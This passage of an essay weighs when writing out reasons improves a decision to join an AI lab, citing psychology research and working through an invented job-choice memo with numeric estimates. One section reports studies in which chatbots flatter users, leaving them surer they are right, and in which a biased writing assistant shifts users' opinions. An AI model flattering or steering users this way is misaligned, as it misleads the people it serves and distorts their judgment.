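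A requirement to give reasons could also influence a choice just by being a nuisance. Stiglitz (2025), in *Empty Reasons?*, studied a rule that required US government officials to give reasons for awarding certain contracts above a set value without competition. Officials could avoid the paperwork by choosing competition, so such a rule might change their decisions without making them think harder.

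A rule that requires written reasons for only one option makes that option more trouble than the other, and nobody has settled which way an applicant to an AI lab ought to be pushed. Promising her colleague a memo only if she accepts would give Ruth a small reason to decline that has nothing to do with the job. She should promise him a two-page memo whether she accepts or declines.

### When analysing reasons makes choices worse

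The best-known evidence against writing out one's reasons comes from *Thinking Too Much* (1991), in which Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler asked students to taste and rate several brands of strawberry jam. Students who analysed why they liked or disliked each jam before rating it agreed less with expert tasters than students who simply tasted and rated the jams.

Wilson and Schooler then had students choose among college courses. Again, those who analysed their reasons made choices that matched expert opinion less well. So did students who had to consider every piece of information about every course.

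The researchers thought that the two exercises harmed decisions in different ways. People who analyse their reasons may focus on whatever is easiest to explain, even if it isn't what matters, and choose on that basis. People who evaluate every feature may find something good and something bad in each option, until the options look much the same. An applicant who compares options in a forty-row spreadsheet could run into the second problem.

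Liu argues that findings like these don't apply to legal rulings, which require analysis, because the harm appears in matters of taste and in how satisfied people are with things they choose for themselves. McMackin and Slovic also found that justifying a judgment can impair it when the task is aesthetic. Writing can help when the task is more analytical. Sieck and Yates found that people who wrote out their thinking were less influenced by whether a choice was described as a gain or a loss.

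Most of what Ruth has to work out is a matter of fact or morality, not taste. Whether better security would bring releases forward is a factual question, however hard to answer, and a vague liking for the lab is no evidence about it. How much risk she may impose on other people is a moral question, and her first feeling about it may be right but deserves some examination. The jam experiment couldn't be repeated on either question, because it compared people's ratings with those of expert tasters, and these questions have no equivalent experts.

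The finding about courses is harder to dismiss than the one about jam, because choosing a course is a little like choosing a job. Both depend partly on facts and partly on what the person will enjoy. Ruth may also have a better idea of whether she would like working with the team after a day in the office than after writing a page of analysis. She could write "I liked them" and stop there. But she might invent reasons for liking them and then treat those reasons as evidence about the lab.

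None of this shows that people should trust their instincts about AI labs. Ben Newell and David Shanks argued in a 2014 review, *Unconscious Influences on Decision Making*, that psychologists had given unconscious thought more credit than the evidence supports, in part because some famous results had simpler explanations. Good instincts also depend on experience. The students had eaten jam before, but hardly anyone has joined several AI labs and found out each time whether it was a mistake.

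### Good reasons for a biased ruling

A more serious problem for the memo is that people can write excellent reasons for a decision that something else produced.

Liu describes an experiment by Spamann and Klöhn in which judges worked through realistic case materials. The judges were more likely to convict a defendant who showed no sympathy for his victim, although his attitude was legally irrelevant. When they then wrote down their reasons, they discussed precedent and policy but not the defendant's character.

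In a 2019 study, Liu and Li found that judges whose rulings had been open to bias could justify them afterwards with respectable legal arguments. Engel contrasts this with Liu's finding that writing reasons before ruling reduces bias. The two results are broadly compatible, since judges can use the same skill at legal argument to test a verdict beforehand and to defend it afterwards.

No reader could have found the bias by examining a single opinion from Spamann and Klöhn's judges, because each one cited proper legal considerations. The researchers found it by comparing judges who had seen different versions of the defendant. Ruth can't be two people, but she can attempt a rough version of the comparison herself. She could ask whether she would find her memo convincing if the lab paid what she earns now, or if a lab she dislikes had made the same promises about security. If a paragraph works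 only for the lab that made her the offer, she should find out why. (There may be a good answer. Labs do differ.)

Someone who is good at arguing can probably talk their way through this thought experiment. It's more useful to do it with the colleague present, since he can pick the lab.

### Memos drafted by a chatbot

Many applicants will be tempted to let an AI model write the memo, and people who want to work at AI labs are more likely than most to use one for other tasks.

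The closest evidence is again about judges. Liu found that delegating the writing of reasons to somebody else, as judges in some courts do with their law clerks, reinforced the judges' biases.

The same thing could happen when an applicant asks a chatbot to write out her reasons, though comparing them to a judge and a law clerk is only an analogy. Suppose Ruth types "help me explain why I'm joining this lab to protect its models" and gets back four polished paragraphs. She never reaches the point where she tries to write down a reason and can't. If the draft is better than anything she had thought of, she may also become surer of a decision she made before reading it. A law clerk who knew the case might at least express doubt to the judge.

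A person who uses an AI model to help with wording can also absorb a view from it. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch and colleagues asked people to write about whether social media is good for society, using a writing assistant set up to favour one side. The assistant's suggestions shifted the opinions people expressed in their text and in a survey afterwards.

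The other worry is that a chatbot will flatter the applicant. Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, found that leading models endorsed their users' actions considerably more often than other people did. Participants who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the flattering answers as better. Models have changed since then and may change again, but an applicant who enjoys a chatbot's comments on their memo should suspect flattery.

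If the lab in question made the chatbot, there is a conflict of interest as well. Companies train their models in how to discuss contested subjects, which may include the dangers of AI and the company's own record. The model may be scrupulously fair about both, and some models criticise their makers quite readily, but Ruth can't establish that by reading its answers. Switching to a competitor's model helps less than one might hope, since every lab has an interest in people thinking that working at a lab is reasonable. Nor do two chatbots make up for the lack of two readers who disagree. (She may also prefer not to type her doubts about a future employer into that employer's product.)

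A chatbot is a poor substitute for a human reader because accountability depends on caring what somebody will think, and Ruth has no reputation to lose with software. If she doesn't like the reply, she can close the window and ask again in a way that is more likely to get the answer she wants.

The model can still be useful as a source of objections, which people are worst at producing for themselves. It is probably safest for Ruth to write the whole draft herself first, including the weak parts. She could then give the model the arguments without saying whose they are or which way she leans, and ask for the strongest case against each. She should write the replies herself. Nobody seems to have tested this procedure on a real career decision, but she would still be doing the part of the work that seems to have helped Liu's judges.

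She could also ask for the best case for taking the job and, in a separate conversation, the best case for refusing it. Both will probably read well, and seeing this may help her give less weight to how well the one she agrees with is written.

Her colleague should know which parts of the memo came from a model. He can check whether she has thought those parts through by asking her to put the memo away and tell him the best argument against her decision.

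## A decision memo worked through

Anton, an invented alignment researcher, has two job offers. He has spent the past year at a small non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and it now wants him to stay permanently. An AI lab has offered him a place on its safety team, where he would look for ways to detect whether a model is hiding its intentions. He must answer both by 20 March. The employers and all the numbers in his memo and in the calculations based on it are also invented.

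In January, ahead of his first call with the lab, Anton asked two people to read a memo before he decided whether to join. Marta once supervised him and has never told him what she thinks of AI labs. Joel is a structural engineer who knows little about AI but checks other people's estimates for a living. Both agreed not to share their opinions until they had read the memo.

### Options and reasons

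Anton starts with the date, the readers and the choices.

> 3 March, for Marta and Joel
>
> I haven't accepted anything and must answer by 20 March. I am comparing the next three years under each of these options:
>
> 1. Join the lab's safety team.
> 2. Take the permanent post at the non-profit.
> 3. Join the lab for one year, on safety work only.

The date will matter if he shows the memo to someone else, because they will want to know whether he wrote it before or after deciding. Using the same three years for every option stops him from comparing the lab's best year with the non-profit's average one.

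Then he lists his reasons.

> Several reasons favor the lab. I could study models before their release, with far more computing power and five colleagues working on the same problem. My results could change how the lab trains its next model, and other labs might copy a method that worked. The team's leader has published findings that embarrassed the lab. I would learn a lot, and the pay is double. There are also reasons against the lab. It might move me to product work, and better detection might let it release stronger models sooner. I would need permission to publish. I would lose shares if I left, which would make leaving harder. Two junior colleagues at the non-profit would lose their supervisor. Some facts favor neither job, since both are in the same city, start in June and would let me keep teaching one evening a week.

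Anton writes next to each reason how he knows it. Five of the eight reasons for joining the lab come from people the lab pays, so he arranges to talk to someone who has left the team.

### Scoring two drafts

The memo of 3 March has 8 reasons for the lab, 5 against and 3 neutral. Its ratio balance index, the share of all reasons that are on the more numerous side, is 8/16, or 0.50.

Suppose Anton had signed the lab's contract first and written the memo a week later. He might have listed 10 reasons for the lab, 1 against and 1 neutral, making the share in favor 10/12, or 0.83. In the 1989 experiment, people who wrote after taking a position listed more one-sided thoughts than those who wrote before.

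Tetlock and colleagues also found that people's thoughts matched their stated opinions more closely when they wrote the thoughts after stating the opinions (a correlation of about 0.75) than when they wrote the thoughts first (about 0.6). Someone reading a memo written after a decision can therefore expect that, whatever the decision is, the reasons will support it.

Anton could improve the late draft's score without thinking any harder. He could add four objections (the commute is longer, the office is noisy, he would have to learn new software, and his aunt will disapprove) and four neutral facts about the lab's history and size. The draft would then have 10 reasons for, 5 against and 5 neutral, and would score 10/20, the same as the honest draft.

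Marta can catch this by asking of each objection, "If this turned out to be worse than you think, would you refuse the job?" None of the objections in the padded draft passes. In the memo of 3 March, three do: the possible move to product work, the effect on releases and the limits on publishing. If four of his reasons for the lab are equally serious, the honest draft scores 4/7, or 0.57, when Marta counts only reasons that could change the decision. The padded draft scores 4/4, or 1. (Nobody seems to have tested this version of the index, and a determined applicant could game it too.)

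A low score shouldn't be the goal, because if one job really is much better than the other, an accurate list of reasons will be lopsided. The index is most useful as a prompt to look again at a list that scored 0.9 or one that came out suspiciously even.

### The estimates that carry the choice

Most of Anton's sixteen points will not affect his decision much. The decision depends mainly on how likely he is to do the promised work in each job, how much good that work would do, and how much harm he would add by working at the lab.

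The recruiter told him that six of the last ten people hired to the safety team were still doing the work they were hired for a year later, so he puts the lab's chance of keeping its promise at 0.6. The non-profit has completed eight of its last ten planned projects, so he estimates a 0.8 chance that it will complete the work it plans. He then scores the value of the work, giving 10 points to three years at the lab if the work goes as promised. He gives the non-profit's work 6 points because its staff can usually test a model only once it is nearly finished.

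| Invented estimate | Lab | Non-profit |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of doing the promised work | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Value of three years of that work | 10 | 6 |
| Chance × value | 6.0 | 4.8 |

The difference is 6.0 − 4.8 = 1.2. The lab job is therefore better only if the harm it adds, beyond any harm from the non-profit job, comes to less than 1.2 points. (The sum assumes that he does nothing useful if the promised work falls through, which is too gloomy about both jobs.)

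Calculating the break-even point is easier than estimating the harm directly. Anton doesn't know how to put an exact figure on the harm of helping an AI lab, but he can ask whether it is larger or smaller than about an eighth of the good the work would do if all went well. Joel, who knows nothing about alignment, can ask him why he thinks it is smaller.

Anton's best guess is 0.8, mostly because better detection might bring releases forward. That leaves the lab ahead, 5.2 to 4.8. He then changes only the chance that the lab keeps its promise.

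| Chance of doing the promised work at the lab | Lab's value before harm | Lab's value after 0.8 of harm | Better option, with the non-profit at 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 7.0 | 6.2 | Lab, by 1.4 |
| 0.60 | 6.0 | 5.2 | Lab, by 0.4 |
| 0.55 | 5.5 | 4.7 | Non-profit, by 0.1 |
| 0.50 | 5.0 | 4.2 | Non-profit, by 0.6 |
| 0.45 | 4.5 | 3.7 | Non-profit, by 1.1 |

The non-profit scores higher if the lab's chance is below 0.56. If one of the six people the recruiter counted has moved to product work, that chance falls to 0.5. Ten people is a very small sample, and the true rate could easily be 0.4 or 0.8. The result is about as sensitive to the other estimates. If the non-profit's chance is 0.9 instead of 0.8, its total rises to 5.4 and it again scores higher.

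So the calculation doesn't settle which job Anton should take, but it shows which facts he needs to find out. An afternoon of checking what happened to those ten people would help him more than another week of thinking about whether the non-profit's work deserves a 6 or a 7. He could also try to change the figure by asking the lab to put the promised work in his contract.

Some readers will reject the scale altogether. A critic who thinks the labs are hastening a catastrophe might put the harm at 50 points, and then nothing Anton learns about the safety team's staffing could justify taking the lab job. Knowing this early would keep him and the critic from wasting time arguing about the staffing.

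Anton may also be tempted to write down a harm of 3 "to be safe". Tetlock and Mellers describe a similar habit among forecasters, who may overstate a threat because underestimating it would be the worse mistake. The caution is reasonable, but an estimate that hides it can't be checked. He could instead write down 0.8, the harm he actually expects, and say separately that the lab must come out ahead by at least half a point.

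### What would change his mind

Anton now writes down which findings would settle the matter before 20 March.

> I will choose the non-profit if fewer than six of the ten people are still doing the work they were hired for, if the lab won't let me talk to anyone who left the team, or if the team's leader resigns. I will choose the lab if it writes the detection work into my contract.

Each of these could happen within two weeks, and Marta and Joel could tell whether it had. A condition such as "If I lose confidence in the lab's values" would be no use to them, because only Anton could judge whether it had happened.

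In the next part of the memo, Anton writes three exit conditions, which are events, named in advance, that would make him leave the job.

> I will give notice within a month if I spend more than half of any six-month period on work outside safety, if the lab releases a model over the safety team's written objection without explaining why, or if a manager tells me to keep a safety finding from outside testers.

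He chose these partly by looking at the calculation. If the lab moves him to product work, he loses the 10 points but goes on adding to the harm for as long as he stays, so that is the case in which he most needs to leave promptly. He also gives himself a deadline, because without one he could agree that the event had happened and still be there two years later. Joel agrees to ask him about all three conditions every December. (Anton could make them public as well, which is a separate decision.)

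Conditions like these can be too strict. It would be silly to resign if a team spent seven months on an emergency that had little to do with safety and then went back to its work. Anton adds that he may overrule a condition, but only after explaining his reasons to Joel in writing before the month is up.

### Irrelevant details

Knowing that Marta and Joel will read the memo could also make Anton's reasoning worse. After visiting both offices, he adds a paragraph of detail to give them the full picture, including that the non-profit's director is cheerful and keeps bees and that its office is above a bakery. He then lowers the non-profit's chance of delivering the promised work from 0.8 to 0.65, although he has learned nothing new about its projects. This reduces the non-profit's total from 4.8 to 3.9, so the lab job could now add 2.1 points of harm instead of 1.2 and still come out ahead.

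This is the dilution effect, in which irrelevant facts sway a judgment. Tetlock and Boettger found it when they asked students to predict the grades of someone called Robert from the hours he studied. They told the students to answer 3.0, about the university average, if they had nothing useful to go on. Some students also read facts about Robert that at least 80% of a separate group had judged useless for predicting his grades. Others read additional facts that were relevant to his grades.

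The table shows how far the predictions were from 3.0, on average. A larger number means a bolder prediction.

| What the students read | Not accountable | Accountable |
|---|---|---|
| Study hours only | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| Study hours and irrelevant facts | 0.32 | 0.11 |
| Study hours and facts pointing the other way | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| Study hours and facts pointing the same way | 0.67 | 0.78 |

Irrelevant facts cut the boldness of the predictions by nearly half among students who didn't have to explain their judgments to anyone, and by about four-fifths among those who expected an interview about them. Students who expected an interview reacted to an irrelevant fact, such as Robert's tennis, almost as strongly as to real evidence against their prediction, such as a hard-working student's boredom with his courses.

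Caution alone doesn't explain the accountable students' predictions. When they knew only the study hours, they predicted as boldly as the other students, and with extra supporting evidence they predicted more boldly. They seem to have tried too hard to find meaning in irrelevant facts. One student decided that Robert was emotionally unstable because he had never dated anyone for longer than two months. Another took his cheerfulness as a sign of superficiality. The students also judged how likely a psychotherapy patient was to be a child abuser, and irrelevant details again influenced the accountable students more.

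Each of these comparisons used groups of only 20 students. The students may also have sensibly assumed that the researchers mentioned the tennis for a reason, since people in ordinary conversation usually leave out what is irrelevant. Igou and Bless (2005), in *The conversational basis for the dilution effect*, found that the effect disappeared when they gave people grounds to doubt this assumption. But Kemmelmeier (2007), in *Does the Dilution Effect Have a Conversational Basis?*, reanalysed their data and found weak support for that explanation at best. Later experiments with witness testimony, reported in *The dilution effect*, still produced dilution after the researchers reduced the conversational cues.

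If the conversational account is even partly right, Anton's readers are more likely than he is to be misled by the bees. He knows he included them only for colour, but Joel may assume they are relevant.

Anton may do better to remove the irrelevant facts before he decides than to remind himself to separate them from the relevant ones. *Separating the wheat from the chaff* (Kemmelmeier, 2004) reports three experiments with 259 people. Instructing people to separate the two didn't reduce the effect, which disappeared only when they removed the irrelevant items before making a judgment.

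So Anton has to delete the paragraph and then estimate the non-profit's chance again from the shorter page. He gets 0.8. He decides what to delete by asking which estimate a detail would change, and in which direction. The bees don't change any estimate, so he cuts them. The interviewer's laugh that bothered Ruth would stay in, because it was relevant to who could stop a release.

Experience may offer some protection, as it perhaps did for the advertising staff in *Do the Right Thing* who discounted uninformative research. Anton has plenty of experience in AI safety but very little in choosing employers.

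### The attraction of the middle

By 8 March, Anton has begun to favour his third option, a year at the lab doing only safety work. It should satisfy friends who think he ought to join and reassure those who think he shouldn't, and he is already imagining how he would explain it.

Simonson (1989), in *Choice Based on Reasons*, showed that an option gains support just by being in the middle. In the main study, 372 students chose between products that were better in one way and worse in another. When a calculator with 16 functions and a 3% risk of needing repair was the simplest and most reliable of three, 26% chose it, compared with 48% when it fell between the other two. Across all the products, options gained about 17.5 percentage points from being in the middle. *Where are the context effects?*, a meta-analysis of 23 papers, confirms that adding an option to a set reliably changes the relative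 popularity of the others.

Accountability's role is less certain. In a pilot study with 147 students, the compromise effect was stronger among those who expected their class to evaluate their choices. In the main study, the difference averaged only 2.6 points and was not statistically significant, perhaps because students at two of the three universities hardly believed anyone would ask.

Simonson also asked 100 other students how the class would react to each choice. They thought a middle option was less likely to be criticized, but no easier to justify. Some described people who pick the middle as "wishy washy". Anton could similarly feel he has good reasons for an option just because nobody attacks it.

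Writing at length won't necessarily protect him. When Simonson had students think aloud, 71% of the decisions that ended in a compromise took more words than the typical decision, compared with 32% of the others. People seem to have compromised after weighing both sides and failing to choose between them.

Anton can correct this by putting the third option through the same calculation as the others. He would spend much of the year learning how the lab works, so he values it at 2 points. The written restriction to safety work raises his chance of doing that work to 0.8, giving the year an expected value of 1.6 points. He would then hope to return to the non-profit for two years of work worth 4 points. That work again has a 0.8 chance of going ahead, but he sees only an even chance that the non-profit would have a place for him.

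Year at the lab: 0.8 × 2 = 1.6

Two years back at the non-profit: 0.5 × 0.8 × 4 = 1.6

Harm, at about a third of 0.8: 0.3

Total: 1.6 + 1.6 − 0.3 = 2.9

That is well below 5.2 for the lab and 4.8 for the non-profit. Even if the non-profit guaranteed him a place, the total would reach only 4.5. By his own figures, the plan that sounded wisest is the worst of the three, and he hadn't noticed because he had never calculated the total.

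A short trial can still be a good idea when a person learns quickly and can go back. Anton wanted the year so that he could change his mind, and his exit conditions already let him do that. The restriction to safety work was also worth having, and he can ask for it in a permanent contract.

### An option nobody would choose

Before offering Anton the safety job, the recruiter had suggested a product role with the same pay and colleagues but no safety work. Anton mentions in his memo that he turned it down, which makes the safety job look like a victory.

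It is also a decoy, which is an option clearly worse than one of the alternatives but not clearly worse than the other. Almost nobody chooses a decoy, but adding one makes people more likely to choose the option that beats it. In Simonson's main study, this effect was stronger among students who expected others to evaluate their choices.

Connolly, Reb and Kausel (2013), in *Regret salience and accountability in the decoy effect*, had students choose among three imaginary jobs. One had more flexible hours, another had a better location, and the third, the decoy, was clearly worse than one of the other two. Of the students given no special instructions, 71% chose the job that was clearly better than the decoy, as did 70% of those told to expect to write an essay about their choice and perhaps be interviewed about it. But the share was 45% among students reminded that they might dislike the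 job they picked and wish they had picked another.

Connolly and colleagues think that people accept a flimsy argument when it only has to satisfy somebody else, but examine it more closely when they imagine living with the result. The study was a weak test of accountability, because the students were choosing hypothetical jobs and only about half of those in the accountable group said they had expected to explain themselves. It is better evidence for the reminder about regret, which also removed the effect in a smaller experiment and in a task about hiring a manager.

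Anton deletes the product role. Then he imagines being miserable at the lab next spring and trying to remember why he went. "It was much better than the other job they offered me" would not comfort him. He repeats the exercise for the non-profit, because imagining regret about only one job would tilt the comparison against that job.

### People he can name

The memo has one more weakness, which biases it against the lab. If Anton leaves the non-profit, two junior colleagues, Ines and Paul, will lose their supervisor halfway through a project. He has written half a page about them and concluded that he can't do that to them, but he has written nothing about anyone who might benefit from his work at the lab, because he doesn't know who they are.

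Tetlock and Boettger (1994), in *Accountability amplifies the status quo effect when change creates victims*, asked people to judge whether a drug was acceptable for the US market. People were especially unwilling to accept risks from a drug that wasn't yet on sale, and more so if they felt accountable for the decision. When such a drug carried a moderate or high risk, accountable people were particularly likely to put off the decision or pass it to someone else, even though the drug would save many more lives than it would take.

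Their explanation is that people generally feel losses more keenly than gains, and that those who have to answer for a decision also want to avoid blame. If somebody approves a drug and it kills a patient, the family knows whom to blame, but patients who die because a drug was delayed rarely learn that it could have saved them.

Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2015), in *Regulating Ambiguous Risks*, make a similar complaint about the US Food and Drug Administration. They argue that the agency worries far more about approving a harmful drug than about holding back a useful one, partly because it fears blame, and that it is too averse to risks whose size is unclear. Anton's lab job also has risks whose size is unclear.

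In the 1994 study, the accountable people who stalled over the risky new drug also thought in more complex ways. Complex thinking was the main sign of good reasoning in the 1989 experiment on known and unknown audiences, but it can also accompany delay, so a memo full of careful qualifications may come from someone trying to avoid a choice.

To correct for this, Anton first imagines that he already works at the lab and that the non-profit is trying to recruit him. If he would stay at the lab in that case, and at the non-profit in the real one, he favors whichever job he already has. He finds that he probably would stay at the lab.

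Then he estimates what Ines and Paul would lose. The non-profit would need about six months to find them another supervisor, and he values that loss at 0.3 points. It belongs in the calculation, but it didn't warrant the half page he had given it. Including it narrows the lab's lead to 4.9 against 4.8.

Tetlock and Boettger were careful about calling such reluctance a bias, since a choice that looks irrational within one ethical view may be reasonable within another. Many people think that causing harm is worse than failing to prevent it, and anyone who thinks so should count the harm from the lab job more heavily. If Anton counted it double, at 1.6 points, the lab would fall to 4.1 and lose. He can state this view openly, as a number that Marta can question. It would be a mistake to let it influence the decision through Ines and Paul, who have nothing to do with whether AI labs are dangerous.

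By 17 March, Anton has spoken to a former member of the safety team, who confirmed the recruiter's count of six out of ten. That leaves the two jobs nearly equal, with the lab ahead only if he gives no extra weight to harm he helps to cause. A written commitment to the detection work would raise his estimate of the lab's chance from 0.6 to 0.7. The lab would then lead by 5.9 to 4.8, or by 5.1 to 4.8 if he counted that harm double. He sends Marta and Joel the last part of the memo.

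> If the lab writes the detection work into my contract by the 19th, I will accept. Otherwise I will stay at the non-profit.

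## What publishing one's reasons does after accepting

Suppose the lab writes the detection work into Anton's contract and he accepts on 19 March. In April, two months before he starts the job, he begins writing a public post about why he is joining. Several friends have asked him to explain, some of them unkindly.

The post can't help him choose between the two jobs, because he has already chosen. Like the late writers in the 1989 experiment, he will probably give reasons that are more one-sided than those in his memo of 3 March. But the researchers recorded the late writers' opinions before the writing began, so the experiment couldn't show whether writing down their reasons changed those opinions.

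### Debaters who argued a side they hadn't chosen

People usually argue for things they already believe, so it is hard to tell whether arguing affects them. Competitive debating avoids this problem because organisers randomly assign debaters to speak for or against a motion. Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021), in *Self-Persuasion*, surveyed 473 debaters from 58 countries at four international tournaments. The 19 motions covered subjects such as geoengineering and breaking up technology companies. Debaters had 15 minutes to prepare, without looking anything up, and filled in a survey just before the speeches began.

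In the survey, debaters first judged how likely a factual statement was to be true. For a motion regretting free movement in the European Union, one statement gave the share of British people who thought the Schengen Area did their country more harm than good. Debaters then judged how likely the side in favour was to win at least half of the debates in other rooms, so their confidence in their own speaking didn't count. Finally, they divided some money between a neutral charity and one connected with the motion. They could win a prize for accuracy on the first two questions.

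Before the debaters knew their sides, the two groups had the same factual beliefs. After 15 minutes of preparation, each group thought the claims that favored its side were more likely to be true. The groups then differed by 7.2 percentage points in their factual beliefs and by 5.9 points in confidence. Their charity donations did not clearly differ at that stage, though a small difference appeared after the debate.

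These gaps are between people who moved in opposite directions. Judges who argued neither side gave answers in between on the factual questions, so a typical debater probably moved about half the gap, for example from 50% to 53% or 54%. Relative to the spread of answers, the effects averaged about a fifth of the size reported in earlier laboratory studies.

However, an hour of listening to the other side left the gaps about as large as before, even though debaters could now list 3.5 opposing arguments on average, up from 2.8. Raising the prize for accuracy from 5 to 50 euros made no clear difference. About 80% of the gap in factual beliefs remained the next day. More experienced debaters shifted about half as much on the facts, but just as much in their confidence.

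Debaters' beliefs shifted toward their own side partly because they thought of almost one more argument for it than for the other side, and didn't allow for having looked harder for those arguments. Schwardmann and colleagues estimate that this imbalance produced 14% of the shift in factual beliefs and 44% of the shift in confidence. Anton could make the same mistake if he finishes his post with ten good reasons for joining and treats the number as evidence, forgetting that he set out to find such reasons.

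Anton's situation differs from that of the debaters, who knew their sides were assigned at random and wanted to win a contest. He chose his side and isn't facing an opponent. A shift of three or four points also wouldn't matter much to someone with an overwhelming case, but it might matter to Anton, who considered the two jobs almost equal until the lab changed his contract.

### Essays against one's own view

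Cognitive dissonance theory is an older explanation of why people come to believe what they say. According to the theory, people feel uncomfortable when their behaviour contradicts their beliefs, and often relieve the discomfort by changing the belief. In the standard test, students write an essay in favour of a policy they oppose. The theory predicts that those who felt free to refuse will change their minds more, because they can't tell themselves they were only following instructions.

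Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, repeated this test with 4,898 students in 39 laboratories. The 1983 experiment they based it on had 30 participants. Most laboratories asked for arguments in favour of raising tuition fees. One group of students was told they were free to refuse, and a second group was simply told to write. A third group was free to refuse and wrote about other policies.

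| What the students wrote | How free they felt to refuse | Support for the policy afterwards (1 to 9) | Change since an earlier survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arguments for the policy, free to refuse | 6.50 | 2.60 | +1.00 |
| Arguments for the policy, under instruction | 4.44 | 2.66 | +0.97 |
| Arguments about other policies, free to refuse | 6.91 | 2.14 | +0.47 |

Being free to refuse made no difference to the students' attitudes towards the policy, although the first column of numbers shows that they had noticed this freedom.

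Writing an essay for the policy did make students more favourable to it, by about half a point compared with students who wrote about something else. The effect was small, about a quarter of a standard deviation, and most of them presumably still disliked the idea of higher fees. Both results held when the researchers left out students who hadn't followed the instructions.

The reason the writing worked is less clear. Students who argued against their own view felt more uncomfortable and conflicted, as the theory predicts. But among those who were free to refuse, the ones who felt worst supported the policy least, which doesn't fit well with the idea that discomfort drives the change. Vaidis and colleagues also consider a simpler explanation, that the students persuaded themselves by spending time thinking of reasons. That would fit the debaters, but the experiment can't show whether it is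 correct.

The students who wrote under instruction changed their opinions as much as those who felt free to refuse. Writing a cheerful post about joining may therefore change a new employee's own opinions, even if the communications team asked for it.

It's uncertain how much any of this affects Anton, because he already thinks he should join, so his view has less room to shift. Writing in favour of an opinion one already holds may strengthen it. The researchers used essays on other policies as their comparison partly for that reason, but they didn't test it. Neither they nor Schwardmann and colleagues compared public with private writing, so their results can't show what posting an article adds to drafting it, and Anton may have done most of the persuading before he publishes.

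### When the published case looks wrong

Suppose that by the following spring, two of Anton's five teammates have moved to product work and the lab has released a model sooner than he expected. His post is still one of the first things people find when they search for his name.

Fox and Staw studied a similar predicament in 1979, using a simulation in which people played managers whose policy was producing bad results. Some of the managers had insecure jobs, and some faced a board that had been sceptical of the policy from the start. Those with both problems had the most to lose by admitting a mistake, and they were the most likely to put more money into the failing policy.

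Anton could have both problems too. He is new, so his position may feel insecure, and the friends who disapproved of his move resemble the sceptical board. If he resigns after a year, he will seem to prove them right. He might "invest more" by staying another year, or by writing a second post about how much he is learning.

Psychologists call this pattern escalation of commitment, and the evidence for it is mixed. In Staw's classic 1976 experiment, people put more money into a failing course of action when they were responsible for having chosen it. FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists one attempt to repeat the experiment that had a mixed result and one that failed. The failed attempt, *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection* (Białek and colleagues, 2021), found no sign of escalation among 365 participants,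 who invested more in the more promising projects. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) reported partial support for Staw's result. However, Sleesman and colleagues reviewed more than 160 studies in 2012 and found strong evidence that people persist more when they have already spent more time or money. Some people in Anton's position will therefore become more committed to their choice, but we shouldn't assume that everyone will.

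In 1992, Simonson and Staw tested six ways of reducing escalation, including the process and outcome accountability described earlier. Pala, Vriens and Vennix summarise the results in *Effects of causal loop diagrams on escalating commitment*. The last column below is only an attempt to apply each method to Anton's circumstances.

| What the researchers did | Did people invest less after bad news? | A rough equivalent for Anton |
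|---|---|---|
| Had people set minimum targets, below which they would change policy | Yes | Exit conditions |
| Made it less threatening to have been wrong | Yes | Friends who say that leaving would be no disgrace |
| Told people that others would judge how they decided | Yes | Joel asking how he reached his view |
| Had people outline the advantages and disadvantages of each option | No | A second memo |
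| Told people that their decisions revealed their ability | No | Friends who treat the job as a test of his judgment |
| Told people that others would judge how the investment turned out | No, they invested more | Friends who ask whether joining was a success |

A balanced list of reasons in a decision memo might well help before a choice. But as the fourth row shows, outlining the pros and cons didn't make people cut their losses once things had started to go wrong. They did better if they had decided in advance what would count as failure.

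The two accountability results are doubtful because later attempts to repeat them failed. Those attempts didn't test the findings about minimum targets or reduced threat, which nobody seems to have retested as carefully.

Boulding and colleagues provide separate support for deciding in advance. In 1997, they tested five procedures for stopping managers from clinging to failing new products. Pala and colleagues report that giving managers better information didn't help, because they distorted it to justify carrying on. The most effective procedures relied less on how managers read the information, and included fixing a stopping rule beforehand and separating the decision about continuing from the original one. Boulding and colleagues also tried letting managers write their own stopping rule, but that isn't among the procedures singled out as most effective.

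This suggests that Anton shouldn't write his exit conditions alone. Marta could draft one of them, and Joel could have a say in whether an event meets a condition. Boulding and colleagues also found that managers kept going if they believed they could control what was uncertain. People often join a lab's safety team because they think they can influence what the lab does, so they may be especially prone to this.

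Pala and colleagues also ran an experiment themselves that comes close to the situation of a person who has published a case. Students played board members of a supermarket chain and wrote a short paragraph on why its discounting strategy was a good one. They then learned that the strategy was going badly. Those who received no help cut their average investment from about €774,000 to €624,000, so writing the paragraph didn't stop them from cutting back, at least when the money was imaginary. Students given a diagram of how the main factors in the business affected one another cut theirs further, from about €760,000 to €433,000. A plain list of the factors seemed to help nearly as much, though the evidence for the list was weaker.

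Everyone in that experiment wrote the paragraph, so the results can't show whether writing it slowed anyone down. But Anton could borrow the method when he reads bad news about the lab. Before deciding what the news means, he could sketch how his work, the team's staffing and the timing of releases affect one another.

### What a late statement can still do

A post written after accepting can tell readers how far the writer endorses the company. Without one, people may assume that anyone who takes the job approves of everything the lab does. Anton might take the same job because he thinks the lab is careful and deserves to lead the field, or because he thinks it is reckless and needs someone watching for hidden intentions in its models. His job title doesn't show which he believes. A clear sentence in a post would, and no experiment is needed to establish that. But the sentence may not be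 candid, because his new manager will read it too and his contract may limit what he can say.

The post also leaves a dated record. If it says that Anton expects his team to see every model at least a month before release, he and everyone else can check next year whether that happened. Research gives some indirect support for keeping such a record. Debaters' beliefs moved within 15 minutes without any new evidence, and people in studies of predecisional distortion misremembered facts in the direction of their choice, so Anton can't rely on remembering what he thought in April. He could also attach the memo of 3 March so that readers can see which reasons he added later.

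A record also helps other people judge the lab. One broken expectation might only show that Anton was naive. If six new employees independently wrote that they expected a month with each model and none of them got it, that would be evidence about what the lab tells its recruits. This is an argument rather than a research finding, and it holds only if people write down expectations specific enough to be proved wrong.

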